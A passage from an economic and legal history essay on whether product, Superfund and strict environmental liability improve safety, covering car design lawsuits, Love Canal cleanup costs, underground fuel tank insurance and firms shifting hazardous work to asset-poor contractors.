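Graham set a demanding test for necessity, counting liability as unnecessary if other pressures would eventually have produced the same improvement. Ford had tested cheap protection for the Pinto's fuel tank by early 1971 but first sold a protected version as the 1977 model. If lawsuits had brought that change forward by three years, they would still have been unnecessary by his test, but everyone who bought a new Pinto in those years would have had a protected tank.

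Reputation and liability are also hard to separate. In its review of the book, FEE, an American free-market foundation, quotes Graham's view that bad publicity, which reduces demand, is "often the most significant" contribution that liability makes to safety. A lawsuit may lead to a newspaper story that frightens buyers, and the company then redesigns the car to win them back. Consumer demand is the immediate cause of the redesign, but the story might never have appeared without the suit. In a study of 29 product liability suits, Joni Hersch and Viscusi found that newspaper reports of pending suits lowered companies' share prices, as did awards against the companies.

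Graham also used a regression, a statistical method that tries to hold other influences constant, to test whether liability affected American road deaths from 1950 to 1988. Greater liability was associated with slightly more deaths, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance. He concluded that any benefit was too small to detect in national totals.

Liability could have had a worthwhile benefit that doesn't show up in total road deaths. Those deaths fell by about a sixth in 1974, when an oil embargo cut driving and Congress lowered speed limits. A safer fuel tank that saved 100 lives a year would be too small an effect to detect in totals that vary this much. Liability itself is also hard to measure. Garber and Adams (1998), who studied the effects of verdicts against carmakers, note that researchers can document trial verdicts, but the terms of settlements are often confidential.

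Studies of other products ran into similar problems:

| Subject | Growth in liability | What happened to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Accidents of all kinds | Many more suits in the 1970s and 1980s | No visible effect on accident rates |
| Private aircraft | Industry's liability costs rose from $24m in 1976 to $210m in 1986 | Fatal accident rate fell more slowly than before |
| Diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus vaccine | From 2 suits a year in 1978–80 to 217 in 1985–87 | Makers went on selling essentially the same vaccine |

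The first of these studies included many accidents that no manufacturer could have prevented. The aircraft figures are more troubling for supporters of liability, because a later study by Randy Nelson and James Drews, published in 2008, offers a reason for them. It found that strict liability had raised the accident rate by reducing sales of new planes, which left pilots flying older, more dangerous ones.

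Paul Rubin and Joanna Shepherd (2007) compared American states that limited liability with states that did not. They estimated that the limits prevented 24,000 accidental deaths between 1981 and 2000. However, they left out motor-vehicle deaths, and some of the limits, such as caps on damages for pain and suffering, also protected doctors. The result is therefore weak evidence about carmakers.

### The carmakers' complaints

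In September 1993, the National Academy of Engineering held a symposium at which industry speakers described how liability affected their engineers. The National Academy Press published the papers the next year in *Product Liability and Innovation*. François Castaing, Chrysler's head of vehicle engineering, made the most specific complaints in *The Effects of Product Liability on Automotive Engineering Practice*. He argued that lawsuits deter new safety features most of all, because engineers who must defend old designs in court avoid radical new ones. He also said that lawsuits discourage candid criticism of existing cars, and that they slow improvements because a jury may take a quick change as an admission of fault.

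In *Product Safety Regulation and the Law of Torts*, Rose-Ackerman (1994) warned that anecdotes are an unreliable basis for policy, and one of Castaing's in the same volume supports her warning. He described a woman who locked herself in her car's trunk to commit suicide, changed her mind and spent nine days inside. According to Castaing, a jury agreed that the carmaker should have fitted a release, and an appeals court upheld the verdict. The facts match *Daniell v. Ford Motor Co.* (1984), but in that case a federal judge rejected the claim without a trial. After several children died in car trunks, regulators later required every new car to have a release inside the trunk.

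Castaing's better evidence was a comparison with Europe. In 1992, Ford faced more than 1,000 product liability suits in the United States, while Ford of Europe faced one. Yet European companies such as Volvo and Mercedes had long led the industry in safety. This is good evidence that carmakers can innovate without American-style lawsuits, but weaker evidence that lawsuits stop them from innovating, because Volvo and Mercedes also sold cars in the United States and could be sued there.

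The air bag is a harder test. Federal regulators first required automatic protection of this kind in November 1970. *What Happens when Air Bags Kill* (Norton, 1998) traces the delays that followed. Carmakers resisted, and regulators repeatedly postponed the rule. The government suspended it in 1976, restored it in 1977 and rescinded it in 1981. After the Supreme Court found the rescission arbitrary, regulators reinstated the rule in 1984, phasing it in from the 1987 models. Carmakers could still fit automatic seat belts instead of air bags until September 1997.

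Fear of lawsuits probably explains little of carmakers' early resistance to air bags. In 1970 most courts still sided with carmakers over injuries suffered in a crash, although an air bag that went off by itself could have led to a suit under older rules.

Lawsuits did little to speed up air bags either. Injured people sued, arguing that a car without an air bag was defective, but federal appeals courts mostly blocked these suits. The judges reasoned that federal rules let carmakers choose between air bags and belts, and that a state jury could not take that choice away. This displacement of state law by federal law is called preemption. The Supreme Court agreed, five to four, in *Geier v. American Honda* (2000).

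Companies that fitted air bags were sued over injuries the bags caused. By October 1997, air bags had killed at least 85 people, 47 of them children, in low-speed crashes they would otherwise have survived. Some bags inflated at up to 211 miles an hour. The federal standard limited the injury to a test dummy in a 30-mile-an-hour crash but let manufacturers choose how fast the bag inflated and where it was placed, so plaintiffs could argue that a gentler design was available. By then air bags had saved far more people than they had killed, but the people they saved had no reason to sue.

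Castaing was therefore right that a new safety feature can bring new lawsuits. A carmaker could be sued over a dangerous air bag but usually not over a missing one, though this imbalance came partly from preemption. The risk of lawsuits also did not stop his own company, Chrysler, which by 1990 was fitting driver's air bags as standard in the cars it built in the United States and advertising them. Regulation and customers gave it reasons to do so.

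His complaint about quick improvements is only partly justified. Federal courts already barred plaintiffs from using a repair made after an accident as proof of negligence, and a 1997 revision of the rule extended the ban to proof of product defects. But some state courts allowed such evidence, and the federal rule did not cover changes made before the plaintiff was hurt.

Babcock's paper reveals more about what the lawyers did. Some manufacturers first tried to make other companies assume their liability by contract, or handed every case to their insurers, but neither approach worked well. The manufacturers then began choosing trial lawyers themselves, assigned their own attorneys to work on each case, and settled selectively, since generous settlements attract new claims. Babcock praised two General Motors colleagues who had won national recognition for controlling the cost of litigation.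 All of this counts as legal insulation because it lowers what a carmaker pays without changing the car, although defending against a weak claim is legitimate.

### Liability and research spending

If Castaing was right about innovation, companies with higher liability costs should do less research. Viscusi and Michael Moore tested this in 1993 by comparing liability costs and research spending across manufacturing firms. Firms with higher liability costs did more research, except at very high levels of liability, where the relationship reversed. At the average level, they estimated that liability raised research spending relative to sales by 15%. The effect was stronger for research on products than on manufacturing processes, which fits the idea that design-defect suits caused it.

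Rose-Ackerman notes that eleven industries had very high liability, including one with asbestos manufacturers and another with makers of fireworks and battery acid. These industries were unusual, and an ordinary carmaker was not necessarily in the same position.

Viscusi acknowledges that the direction of cause is also uncertain. Industries with many patents or rapid technological change tend to have higher liability costs, perhaps because courts distrust new technology. If so, innovation raises liability, and the comparison exaggerates how much liability encourages research. Research spending is only a rough guide to safety, since a company may spend it on a faster engine.

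Alberto Galasso and Hong Luo later found a cleaner test in medical implants. A small company, Vitek, had sold jaw implants made with Teflon from the chemical company DuPont. The implants failed and Vitek went bankrupt in 1990, so patients sued DuPont. Large plastics suppliers concluded that selling small amounts of material to implant makers was not worth the risk, and several withdrew. In a 2022 study, Galasso and Luo compared implant patents with patents for other medical devices before and after these events. Implant patenting fell sharply, but the suppliers' own patenting of plastics did not change significantly.

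Galasso and Luo's implant study is better evidence than a comparison of industries, because the sudden rise in liability came from one product's failure rather than a general surge in implant research. It also shows how a judgment-proof company can shift its liability to somebody else. But the plastics suppliers could leave the implant market and lose almost nothing, while a carmaker can't stop making cars. The study also counted inventions rather than injuries, so it can't show how many of the implants that were never developed would have been safe.

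Their other work points the opposite way. In 2017 they found that state laws limiting the liability of doctors and hospitals were associated with fewer medical-device patents, presumably because doctors then had less reason to buy devices that would protect them from suits. In a later study, they found that inventors produced more technology for reducing radiation after news reports that patients had received overdoses in CT scanners. That supports Graham's view of publicity, in a field where researchers could measure the response more precisely. Garber (1993), in *Product Liability and the Economics of Pharmaceuticals and Medical Devices*, had found that liability both encouraged companies to invest in safer devices and led them to withdraw products that doctors generally considered beneficial.

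### Why a company might avoid analysing a risk

Castaing's complaint about candid criticism is the hardest to check against the history of products, because it concerns documents that engineers never wrote. In his example, an engineer proposes brakes that pulse 20 times a second instead of five. If someone later sues the company over the old brakes, their lawyer can present her proposal as proof that the company knew those brakes were deficient.

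Later experiments suggest that such fears are reasonable. In a study Viscusi published in 2000, mock jurors were more likely to punish companies that had compared risks with costs. In one version, he told them the company had followed the same procedures as federal road-safety regulators and used the regulators' value for a life, which is higher than the usual compensation for a death. They still awarded punitive damages.

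Hindsight also makes people judge risky decisions more harshly. Viscusi asked some people whether a railway should take a particular risk and asked others to judge the decision after an accident. The first group favoured taking the risk, while the second considered it reckless and awarded punitive damages. Judges were more consistent in this experiment, but they were biased towards familiar risks. When Viscusi asked state judges which of two drugs a company should sell, 57% chose one with a known 1 in 100,000 risk of death over a newer one with an uncertain risk, for which the best estimate was 1 in 150,000. They explained that companies get less blame for familiar hazards.

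*Anderson v. General Motors* (1999) arose from a crash in Los Angeles on Christmas Eve 1993, when a drunk driver hit a 1979 Chevrolet Malibu from behind. The fuel tank caught fire and severely burned Patricia Anderson, her four children and a friend. Their lawyers showed the jury a 1973 memo in which Edward Ivey, a General Motors engineer, had estimated the cost of deaths in fuel fires. He multiplied 500 deaths a year by $200,000 each and divided by the 41 million General Motors cars on the road, which gave about $2.40 per car. The plaintiffs said a safer design would have cost $8.59 per car. The jury awarded $107.6 million in compensation and $4.8 billion in punitive damages. The judge cut the punitive award to about $1.1 billion, and the parties later settled.

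Ivey divided the cost of one year's deaths by the number of cars in use, so his $2.40 was the cost per car per year. Jurors who compared it directly with the $8.59 design would have concluded that General Motors had let people burn to save about $6 a car. But General Motors built about 5 million cars a year, so the deaths cost about $20 per new car over its lifetime. Even at $200,000 a life, the $8.59 design would have been worth its cost if it prevented a little under half of the deaths. A company that encouraged its engineers to check each other's risk calculations might have caught the mistake.

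In another case, jurors awarded $250 million in punitive damages against Chrysler over a minivan's door latch. Chrysler had calculated that a new latch would cost $100,000 in retooling and 50 cents per vehicle, and decided it was not worthwhile. An appeals court overturned the award in 2001. Viscusi presents the case as punishment for analysing a risk, but the plaintiffs' lawyers also accused Chrysler of concealing the defect, and the jury may have been punishing that. He also cites the Pinto memo as an analysis of moving the fuel tank, although Ford's memo was about rollovers. The claim that the analysis itself provokes jurors is therefore better supported by the experiments than by the trials, though mock jurors do not hear weeks of testimony.

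The risk of punitive damages can discourage safety work. Suppose a study of a fuel system has a 30% chance of finding a change that would save the company $10 million in claims, after paying for the change. The study's expected benefit is $3 million. In the other 70% of cases, the engineers decide that no change is worth its cost, and their comparison of costs and benefits stays in the company's files. If that document raises the chance of a $100 million punitive award by five percentage points, it adds $5 million to the company's expected costs. Because there is a 70% chance that the study produces such a document, its expected cost is $3.5 million. This exceeds the expected benefit, so the company does better without the study, and its customers lose a 30% chance of a safer car.

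Not testing a product is also a legal risk, since a plaintiff can argue that a careful company would have tested it. The strength of the incentive to stay ignorant depends on whether jurors punish a company more for failing to look for a risk or for knowing about it and not fixing it. The experiments that Viscusi describes compared companies that analysed a risk with companies that did not, but they did not address why the second group had done no analysis.

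### The "uneasy case" and the reply

In 2010, Polinsky and Shavell questioned the value of product liability for widely sold goods, relying heavily on the accident studies. They reasoned that liability should be credited only with the safety it adds to what customers and regulators already achieve. For cars, they thought it probably added little, because journalists and regulators watch popular products closely and buyers react to bad news. Audi's American sales, for example, fell by 69% after reports in the 1980s that its cars accelerated by themselves.

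A federal study later found the drivers at fault in the Audi case, so the case shows that buyers react to alarming stories, but not that they can tell a dangerous car from a safe one.

Goldberg and Zipursky (2010), in *The Easy Case for Products Liability Law*, called the evidence "surprisingly scant". They objected to discarding a whole body of law just because social scientists had not measured its benefits, and doubted that any other body of law would pass such a test. They also thought that Polinsky and Shavell trusted markets and regulators too much. Their main argument was a moral one that accident statistics cannot refute: a person whom a company has wrongfully injured should be able to hold it to account.

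Polinsky and Shavell replied to their critics in *A Skeptical Attitude About Product Liability Is Justified* (2010). They denied wanting to abolish liability for all widely sold products, and pointed out that their critics had cited no study in which product liability reduced accident rates and had not discussed its legal costs. They also doubted that lawsuits reveal much about popular products, because they thought those products' problems would probably come to light anyway. The Pinto is evidence against this last point, since plaintiffs' lawyers supplied some of the information that led to its recall.

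The two sides agree that markets and regulation improve safety and that lawsuits can only add to this. They disagree about how much lawsuits add, and the existing studies of cars are too imprecise to settle the question. Suppose that suits against carmakers cost $1 billion a year in legal fees and that a life is worth $10 million. The suits would be worth those fees if they prevented 100 deaths a year. That is 0.25% of 40,000 road deaths, far too small a change to detect with a regression like Graham's.

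## Hazardous waste from 1980: cleanup liability and what plants changed

Buried chemical waste may take decades to reach anyone, and by then the land has often changed hands and the firm that buried the waste may no longer exist. That makes it harder to identify who is responsible than after a car crash, when an injured person can usually find out who made the car. Congress passed a law to deal with this problem in 1980, after a disaster in Niagara Falls, New York.

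### Love Canal and the Superfund law

Love Canal was a half-dug waterway that its developer had abandoned by 1910. The Hooker Chemical Company began dumping waste there in 1942 and buried about 20,000 tons over eleven years, with the government's approval, as Kleiman notes in *Love Canal*. In 1953, Hooker covered the canal and sold the land to the local school board for one dollar. According to the Niagara Gazette's *Love Canal Chronology*, Hooker put a clause in the deed denying responsibility for future damage from the chemicals. The clause offered Hooker only legal protection and did nothing to stop the drums from leaking.

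The board built a school on the site, and about 100 homes followed. In the late 1970s, heavy rain brought the chemicals to the surface. *The Love Canal Tragedy* (Beck, 1979) described drums breaking through back gardens and children coming in from play with burns on their hands and faces. Beck, who ran the regional office of the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), wrote that Congress had passed laws on handling new waste, but that liability for old waste was a "missing link", partly because dump sites change owners so often.

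In December 1980, Congress passed the Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act, usually called Superfund after the trust fund it created. The law lets the EPA clean up a site and bill the responsible parties, or order them to do the work. EPA's *Superfund Liability* lists four groups that may have to pay: the site's current owners and operators, its owners and operators at the time of the dumping, the firms whose waste went there, and the transporters who chose the site.

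Cleanup liability is strict, so a firm cannot defend itself by showing that it followed industry practice. It is also retroactive, so it covers waste that firms buried before 1980. Courts have generally made it joint and several, so if nobody can separate the harm each party did, the government can collect the whole cost from any one of them. According to EPA, the government need not prove that a particular firm's waste leaked, only that waste of the same type was found at a site where there has been a leak or the threat of one. *Tomorrow's News Today* (2014) reports that the Supreme Court later made it easier for defendants to argue that a harm can be divided.

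Hooker had hoped that selling the land would end its responsibility, but the deed did not protect its corporate successor, Occidental. A firm can escape Superfund liability if an unrelated third party caused the leak, and Occidental blamed the later owners of the land. In 1988, a federal court rejected this defence because Occidental had contractual relationships with those owners, according to the Environmental Law Reporter's *United States v. Hooker Chems. & Plastics Corp* (1988). Hooker's sale of the land had helped to create those relationships.

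Occidental settled with the federal government in 1995, 16 years after the government sued. It paid $129 million, including $28 million in interest. The Justice Department's *Occidental to Pay $129 Million in Love Canal Settlement* (1995) attributed part of the delay to Occidental's "extensive litigation to test the limits" of the law.

### Why a firm cares who else uses a landfill

Suppose a manufacturer can send its waste to a cheap landfill or to a careful one that costs $500,000 more. At either site, its drums would make up 5% of the waste, and a cleanup would cost $30 million. By the time of the cleanup, the firms that supplied 80% of the cheap site's waste will be bankrupt, while every firm that used the careful site will be able to pay.

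| | Cheap site | Careful site |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of a cleanup | 20% | 2% |
| Manufacturer's bill if it owes only its own share | $1.5m | $1.5m |
| Manufacturer's bill under joint and several liability | $7.5m | $1.5m |
| Expected cost, own share only | $300,000 | $30,000 |
| Expected cost, joint and several | $1,500,000 | $30,000 |

The manufacturer's bill is $7.5 million if the solvent firms divide the cost in proportion to their waste. Together they sent 20% of the total, and the manufacturer sent a quarter of that 20%.

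If the manufacturer were liable only for its own share, choosing the careful site would save it $270,000 in expected cleanup costs, less than the $500,000 in extra fees. Under joint and several liability, the careful site saves it $1.47 million, so it pays the higher fees. It also has a reason to find out who else uses a landfill and whether they could pay for a cleanup.

The rule changes the manufacturer's choice by charging it for other firms' waste. The manufacturer spends $500,000 to avoid $270,000 of expected cleanup costs from its own drums. This may still benefit society if losing customers that can pay for cleanup makes the cheap site's operator improve or close it. But a customer with only $2 million in assets would save at most $370,000 by moving, so it stays, and the cheap site can end up with the customers least able to pay for its cleanup.

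### Charging firms for the past

Hooker stopped dumping at Love Canal 27 years before Superfund became law, so the law could not change how it buried the drums. Retroactive liability determines who pays for an old harm, and can deter future harm only by example. A firm that saw Occidental pay for dumping that officials had approved might conclude that obeying current rules is not enough, but it would learn little about how to handle hazards that nobody has yet recognized.

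Many people who helped make or apply such laws seem to have cared more about fairness than deterrence. Baron, Gowda and Kunreuther (1993), in *Attitudes toward managing hazardous waste*, sent hypothetical cases to legislators, judges, executives, environmentalists and others. When a company had followed the standards of the 1960s and believed its waste was harmless, respondents charged it an average of 42% of the cleanup cost. More than three quarters charged a company the same amount whether a higher penalty would lead firms to adopt better technology or to stop making a useful product. Few recipients returned the questionnaire (only about 9% of the legislators did), so the averages may not represent each group.

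Retroactive charges can even reduce care. Boyd and Kunreuther (1995), in *Retroactive Liability and Future Risk*, reasoned that paying for an old harm can leave a firm with too little money to pay for the next one. For example, suppose a petrol station worth $300,000 faces a 30% chance of a leak costing $250,000. A new tank costs $50,000 and cuts the chance to 5%, so the owner buys it to save $62,500 in expected costs. If the station first has to pay $150,000 for an old leak, it has only $150,000 left to lose. The new tank then saves it at most $37,500 in expected costs, so the owner keeps the old one.

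### How much of the money went to lawyers

Superfund also led to many disputes involving firms and their insurers. RAND researchers measured transaction costs, which are mainly what the parties spend on deciding who is liable rather than on investigating and cleaning up a site. *Superfund and Transaction Costs* (Acton, Dixon and colleagues, 1992) studied insurers and very large firms. *Private-Sector Cleanup Expenditures and Transaction Costs at 18 Superfund Sites* (Dixon, Drezner and Hammitt, 1993) then surveyed 108 smaller firms.

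| Who spent the money | Period | Share spent on transaction costs |
|---|---|---|
| Insurers | 1986–89 | 88% |
| Five firms with revenue above $20 billion | 1984–89 | 19% |
| Firms with revenue of $1 billion to $20 billion | 1981–91 | 19% |
| Firms with revenue of $100 million to $1 billion | 1981–91 | 15% |
| Firms with revenue below $100 million | 1981–91 | 60% |
| All private firms at the 18 sites (estimate) | 1981–91 | 32% |

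Small firms spent a larger share on transaction costs mainly because they had usually sent less waste. A firm that owes $20,000 for a cleanup may need $30,000 of legal work, which would be 60% of its total spending. The estimated share for all firms is imprecise, with a 90% confidence interval of 20% to 44%. Insurers' share was so high partly because they fought their own policyholders over whether old policies covered pollution.

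RAND's *Fixing Superfund* estimated that 36% of the $11.3 billion that firms and insurers together had spent through 1991 went to transaction costs. That is about 56 cents for every dollar of investigation and cleanup, a lower ratio than Polinsky and Shavell report for product liability. At the 18 sites, transaction costs were 51% of spending before detailed studies of a site began and 20% once the main cleanup was under way. RAND expected a final share of 23% to 31%.

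A firm that persuades a court to reduce its share of a cleanup bill has paid for legal protection that shifts the expense to another firm or the public. But negotiations over shares also led private firms to pay for cleanups that taxpayers would otherwise have funded.

Spending was very uneven across firms. In the survey by Dixon and colleagues, about a third of the firms had spent less than $1,000, while 7% of the firms accounted for 77% of the spending. A plant manager deciding what to do with new waste would have worried more about the small chance of a very large bill than about the typical one.

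### What changed inside plants

A metalworking plant might use a chlorinated solvent to clean grease off its parts. It boils the solvent in a tank, and the vapour condenses on the cold metal and carries the grease away. Some vapour escapes, and a toxic sludge builds up at the bottom of the tank.

The surest way to avoid a bill for this sludge is to produce less of it. Engineers can cover the tank, add cooling coils that condense escaping vapour, and distil dirty solvent for reuse. They can also replace the solvent with a water-based detergent, which eliminates the chlorinated waste but leaves oily wastewater that the plant must treat. Both approaches are known as waste minimization, and they are safety investments if the new process does not create an equal hazard elsewhere.

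A plant can also treat waste on its own site, for example by burning it. This keeps its waste from mixing with that of companies that might go bankrupt, but the plant is responsible for its own ash, fumes and spills. If it still ships waste elsewhere, it can audit the disposal site first. An auditor checks the landfill's liner and groundwater monitoring wells, and the operator's finances and insurance. The engineering checks can help the plant choose a safer landfill, while the financial checks mainly show whether someone else could pay for a leak.

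Superfund also changed land sales, because a new owner can be liable for a previous owner's waste. Buyers and lenders began hiring consultants to research a property's past uses and test its soil. In 2002, Congress protected some buyers from liability if they made "all appropriate inquiry" before the purchase, as the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Environmental Response, Compensation, and Liability Act* explains. A buyer may commission the assessment only to qualify for this protection, but it can still uncover a leak. The assessment also gives the seller a reason to keep the land clean, since contamination lowers the price.

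### Evidence from waste shipments

Plants also had reasons other than liability to change. A 1984 law began to restrict the burial of untreated hazardous waste, and its first bans, on solvents, took effect in November 1986. It also required firms that shipped hazardous waste to certify that they had a programme to reduce it. A 1986 law made factories report their toxic releases to the public, starting with those of 1987. A plant that stopped sending solvent to landfills in 1987 may have been obeying the ban, and one that cut its emissions in 1989 may have done so because its managers feared a story in the local newspaper. The public reports start too late to show what plants released before Superfund.

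Comparing choices that firms made at the same time avoids much of this problem. *The Determinants of Hazardous Waste Disposal Choice* (Alberini and Bartholomew, 1999) examined where Californian firms sent waste solvents in 1995. The firms considered existing contamination at a site and the facility's track record, as well as price. They all faced the same national restrictions on burial and the same reporting law, so neither can easily explain why they preferred one facility to another. Fear of future liability can explain it, although a firm might also avoid a contaminated site because regulators could close it.

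Shipments of similar solvents from across the country in 1988–1990 also suggest that liability affected where firms sent their waste. Firms were less likely to send it to states whose own cleanup laws imposed both strict liability and joint and several liability. The effect was no stronger for wealthy firms, although they had more to lose.

This evidence shows where waste went and how firms disposed of it, but not how much leaked. Sending drums to a better landfill reduces harm, but sending them to a state with weaker liability law may not. Firms could also respond to costly disposal by dumping illegally or by shifting risky work to companies with few assets.

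*Does Tort Reform Matter in Environmental Outcomes?* (Marchand, 2016) suggests that joint and several liability can make pollution worse. It found that toxic emissions fell after states limited the rule in ordinary injury suits, perhaps because plaintiffs then had more reason to sue small careless firms instead of only rich ones. This is weak evidence against Superfund, because the paper is a student essay and the state reforms did not change the federal law.

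### Underground fuel tanks

The clearest redesign was of underground fuel tanks, which Superfund mostly leaves out because the law excludes petroleum. The United States had about 1.4 million of these tanks in the early 1990s, and by some official estimates as many as 35% were leaking. Before 1990, nearly all were single-walled and made of bare steel, which rusts in damp soil. Fuel could then seep into groundwater for years before anyone noticed.

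Engineers knew several ways to prevent this. A fibreglass tank does not rust, and a second wall can contain a leak from the first. Owners can connect a steel tank to a block of a more reactive metal, such as zinc or magnesium, which corrodes in its place. A small electric current can also protect the steel. To detect leaks, owners can install sensors, dig monitoring wells, or compare how much fuel they receive with how much they sell.

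Federal rules issued in 1988 required new tanks to resist corrosion and have leak detection when installed. Existing tanks needed leak detection by December 1993 and corrosion protection by December 1998. Owners also had to show that they could pay for a leak, usually with at least $1 million of cover for each incident. This requirement addressed the judgment-proof problem, since a serious leak could easily cost more than a small petrol station was worth.

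Station owners protested that private insurance was scarce and expensive, and many states set up public funds to cover them instead. These funds got most of their money from fuel taxes and typically charged owners about $100 a year for each tank, whatever its condition. Boyd and Kunreuther saw a case for using public money to clean up old leaks, because it left owners with more to lose from future ones. But the funds also paid for future leaks, which removed much of the owners' reason to prevent them.

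Michigan provided a test of this argument when its fund ran out of money and closed to new claims in 1995. Owners there had to buy private insurance from July of that year, while Illinois and Indiana kept their funds. *Risk-Based Pricing and Risk-Reducing Effort* (Yin, Kunreuther and White, 2009) reports that one large insurer charged a base price of $185 a year for a new double-walled tank and $1,850 for a single-walled tank at least 35 years old. The insurer gave discounts for better leak detection and charged more after a leak. Replacing the old tank with a new double-walled one could therefore save an owner $1,665 a year in premiums, but would save nothing in fees to a typical state fund.

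| | Michigan | Illinois |
|---|---|---|
| Leaks a year per 100 facilities, 1990–94 | 6.51 | 5.23 |
| Leaks a year per 100 facilities, 1996–2003 | 2.56 | 2.82 |
| Reduction | 61% | 46% |

Leaks would probably have fallen substantially in Michigan even without private insurance, as they did in Illinois. Owners in both states were closing old stations and preparing for the 1998 deadline. But Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 leaks per 100 facilities more than Illinois's, a difference of more than 20% of Michigan's original rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this extra drop amounted to about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and saved about $400 million in cleanup costs, before subtracting what owners spent on better tanks.

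This estimate may be too high, because Michigan started with more leaks and older tanks than Illinois, and the federal deadline might have produced a larger drop there anyway. If Michigan's rate would otherwise have fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50, and insurance prevented about 2,000 leaks instead of 3,200. Still, Michigan's rate ended up below Illinois's, which is hard to explain by its worse starting point alone.

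The number of facilities that closed does not explain the difference either, because the two states lost similar proportions. The Michigan facilities that closed had been especially prone to leaks, which accounts for part of the state's larger improvement. But even among facilities that stayed open, the rate fell more in Michigan, from 8.08 to 3.51, than in Illinois, where it fell from 6.27 to 3.72. The Michigan facilities that stayed open also removed more of their old tanks.

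Private insurance might have encouraged owners to hide leaks, since reporting one raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues consider this unlikely because owners risked a federal penalty of $11,000 a day and would have had trouble selling contaminated land. But they compared only one state that changed its policy, Michigan, with two neighbours, so an unrelated event in Michigan could have affected the result.

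Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011) argue in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail?* that compulsory insurance can work where fines and safety rules do not. A small fuel station can escape a fine by going bankrupt, and regulators cannot inspect every tank, but they can easily check whether each owner has insurance. Insurers then judge the risk, which is practical for fuel tanks because the most important facts, such as a tank's age, material and history of leaks, are easy to record.

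## Moving hazardous work beyond the reach of liability, 1980s to today

Small petrol stations often can't pay for a large leak. A big chemical company usually can, but it may be able to hand its most dangerous work to a company that can't. In 1973, Allied Chemical subcontracted production of the pesticide Kepone to Life Sciences Products, a small firm that two former Allied employees owned and ran. Life Sciences bought its raw materials from Allied and sold the finished Kepone back to it. *Accidents Waiting to Happen* (Alberini and Austin, 1999) reports that Kepone dust covered the plant's floor, fumes sometimes stopped traffic nearby, and both companies illegally discharged the pesticide into the James River in Virginia. It also reports that in 1975 EPA decided that the plant should be dismantled and fined Life Sciences $3.8 million, which the firm, worth $32, never paid.

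Allied may have had other reasons to use a subcontractor, but subcontracting can also reduce the amount a company expects to pay for accidents. Suppose a company worth $1 billion runs a process with a 10% chance of doing $200 million of harm. Under strict liability, it expects to pay $20 million. A contractor with only $5 million in assets would expect to pay $500,000 for the same risk. If courts do not hold the first company responsible for the contractor's accidents, the two firms can share an expected saving of $19.5 million.

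The move would be profitable even if the contractor's carelessness doubled the chance of harm to 20%. Expected harm would rise by $20 million, but the contractor's expected payment would rise to only $1 million.

### Small firms in dangerous trades

Ringleb and Wiggins (1990), in *Liability and Large-Scale, Long-term Hazards*, looked for this behaviour across the American economy, focusing on hazards that cause disease long after exposure, such as workplace carcinogens. A small company that handles such a substance can pay out its profits and close before anyone falls ill. Hansmann and Kraakman, in *Toward Unlimited Shareholder Liability for Corporate Torts*, note that after a company dissolves, its shareholders usually remain liable for its debts for only three to five years.

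Ringleb and Wiggins used a regression to study how many small firms entered each industry between 1967 and 1980, when liability for diseases caused by hazardous work was growing. In hazardous industries, the number of small firms grew noticeably faster than the general trend. Ringleb and Wiggins interpreted this as a sign that large companies were splitting off dangerous tasks to protect their assets.

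The regression counted new firms but could not show why people had founded them. Hansmann and Kraakman point out that it did not distinguish subsidiaries of large companies from independent businesses. Liability can also attract new firms without any large company giving up work, for example by raising established firms' costs and so the price a new firm can charge. The federal government began regulating workplace safety and pollution during the same years, and some of its rules exempt small firms.

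Oil shipping provides more direct evidence of motive. After the Exxon Valdez spill, Congress effectively removed the dollar limits on liability for oil spills in the Oil Pollution Act of 1990. *The Judgment Proof Opportunity* (van 't Veld, Rausser and Simon, 1997) collects press reports of how companies reacted. Shell and Elf Aquitaine said they would carry less oil to the United States in ships they owned or managed. Refiners began to avoid owning oil until it reached their plants, and a Texas trader offered to own it for them during the voyage for at least 10 cents a barrel. Some shipowners prepared to put each tanker in a separate company, so that they could not lose their other ships to claims over one ship's spill.

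Single-ship companies owned 29.6% of the ocean-going tankers trading in the United States in 1980 and 45.5% in 1991. The 1990 law cannot explain the whole increase, because most of those years came before it. The press reports are better evidence of the law's effect, although they describe what companies planned, not how many spills resulted.

van ’t Veld and colleagues also showed in a formal model that liability can change which firms survive. If large and small firms are equally good at producing and at preventing accidents, liability gives the small ones an advantage, because bankruptcy lets them avoid more of the cost. A large firm can overcome this only if its size makes it cheaper to run or to keep safe.

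### Why strict liability seemed to cause spills

By the late 1980s, many states had "mini-Superfund" laws for contaminated sites that the federal programme did not cover. Twenty-seven states imposed strict liability under these laws in 1987, and 40 did by 1995. The rest relied on negligence. Researchers could therefore compare states with different rules, though the federal law also applied in all of them.

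Alberini and Austin (1998), in *Strict Liability as a Deterrent in Toxic Waste Management*, used an EPA database of reported chemical accidents to count spills at fixed sites in each state from 1987 to 1995, with separate counts for acids, ammonia, chlorine and several solvents. They adjusted for the number of factories and mines, the amount of hazardous waste, and conditions that might affect whether people reported spills.

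States with strict liability generally had 30% to 70% more spills than expected after this adjustment. When Alberini and Austin also accounted for the types of factory in each state, the difference disappeared for solvents but remained for ammonia and chlorine. Taken at face value, the results suggested that strict liability had made firms more careless.

A state with many chemical spills has more reason to adopt strict liability. Suppose spills injure 20 people a year in one state and eight in another. The first adopts strict liability and its injuries fall to 15, while the second keeps negligence and stays at eight. A researcher who then compares the two states will find almost twice as many injuries under strict liability, even though the law cut the first state's injuries by a quarter.

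In their 1999 paper, Alberini and Austin tried to correct for this. They counted people injured by spills at plants instead of counting spills, because reports often left out how much had leaked. A simple regression again made strict liability look harmful, with more than twice as many injuries as under negligence. Allowing for permanent differences between states reduced the gap to about 40%. That comparison could still mislead if states changed their laws when spills were getting worse.

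Alberini and Austin therefore first estimated each state's probability of having strict liability from its earlier spills and injuries, which were strong predictors, and from its industries, its residents' education and other characteristics. When they then related injuries to this estimated probability instead of to the law itself, the association reversed. They now estimated that a state with strict liability would have about half as many injuries as a similar state with negligence, although changes over time that affected all states offset part of the difference.

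Among states with strict liability, injuries fell by about 10% for every five years the law had been in force. This slower decline is probably a safer guide to the law's effect than the estimate of one half. The two-step method assumes that some of the characteristics used to predict whether a state had the law, such as education, affect injuries only through the law. States with less educated residents were less likely to adopt strict liability. If they also had older or more dangerous plants, the method would overstate the law's effect.

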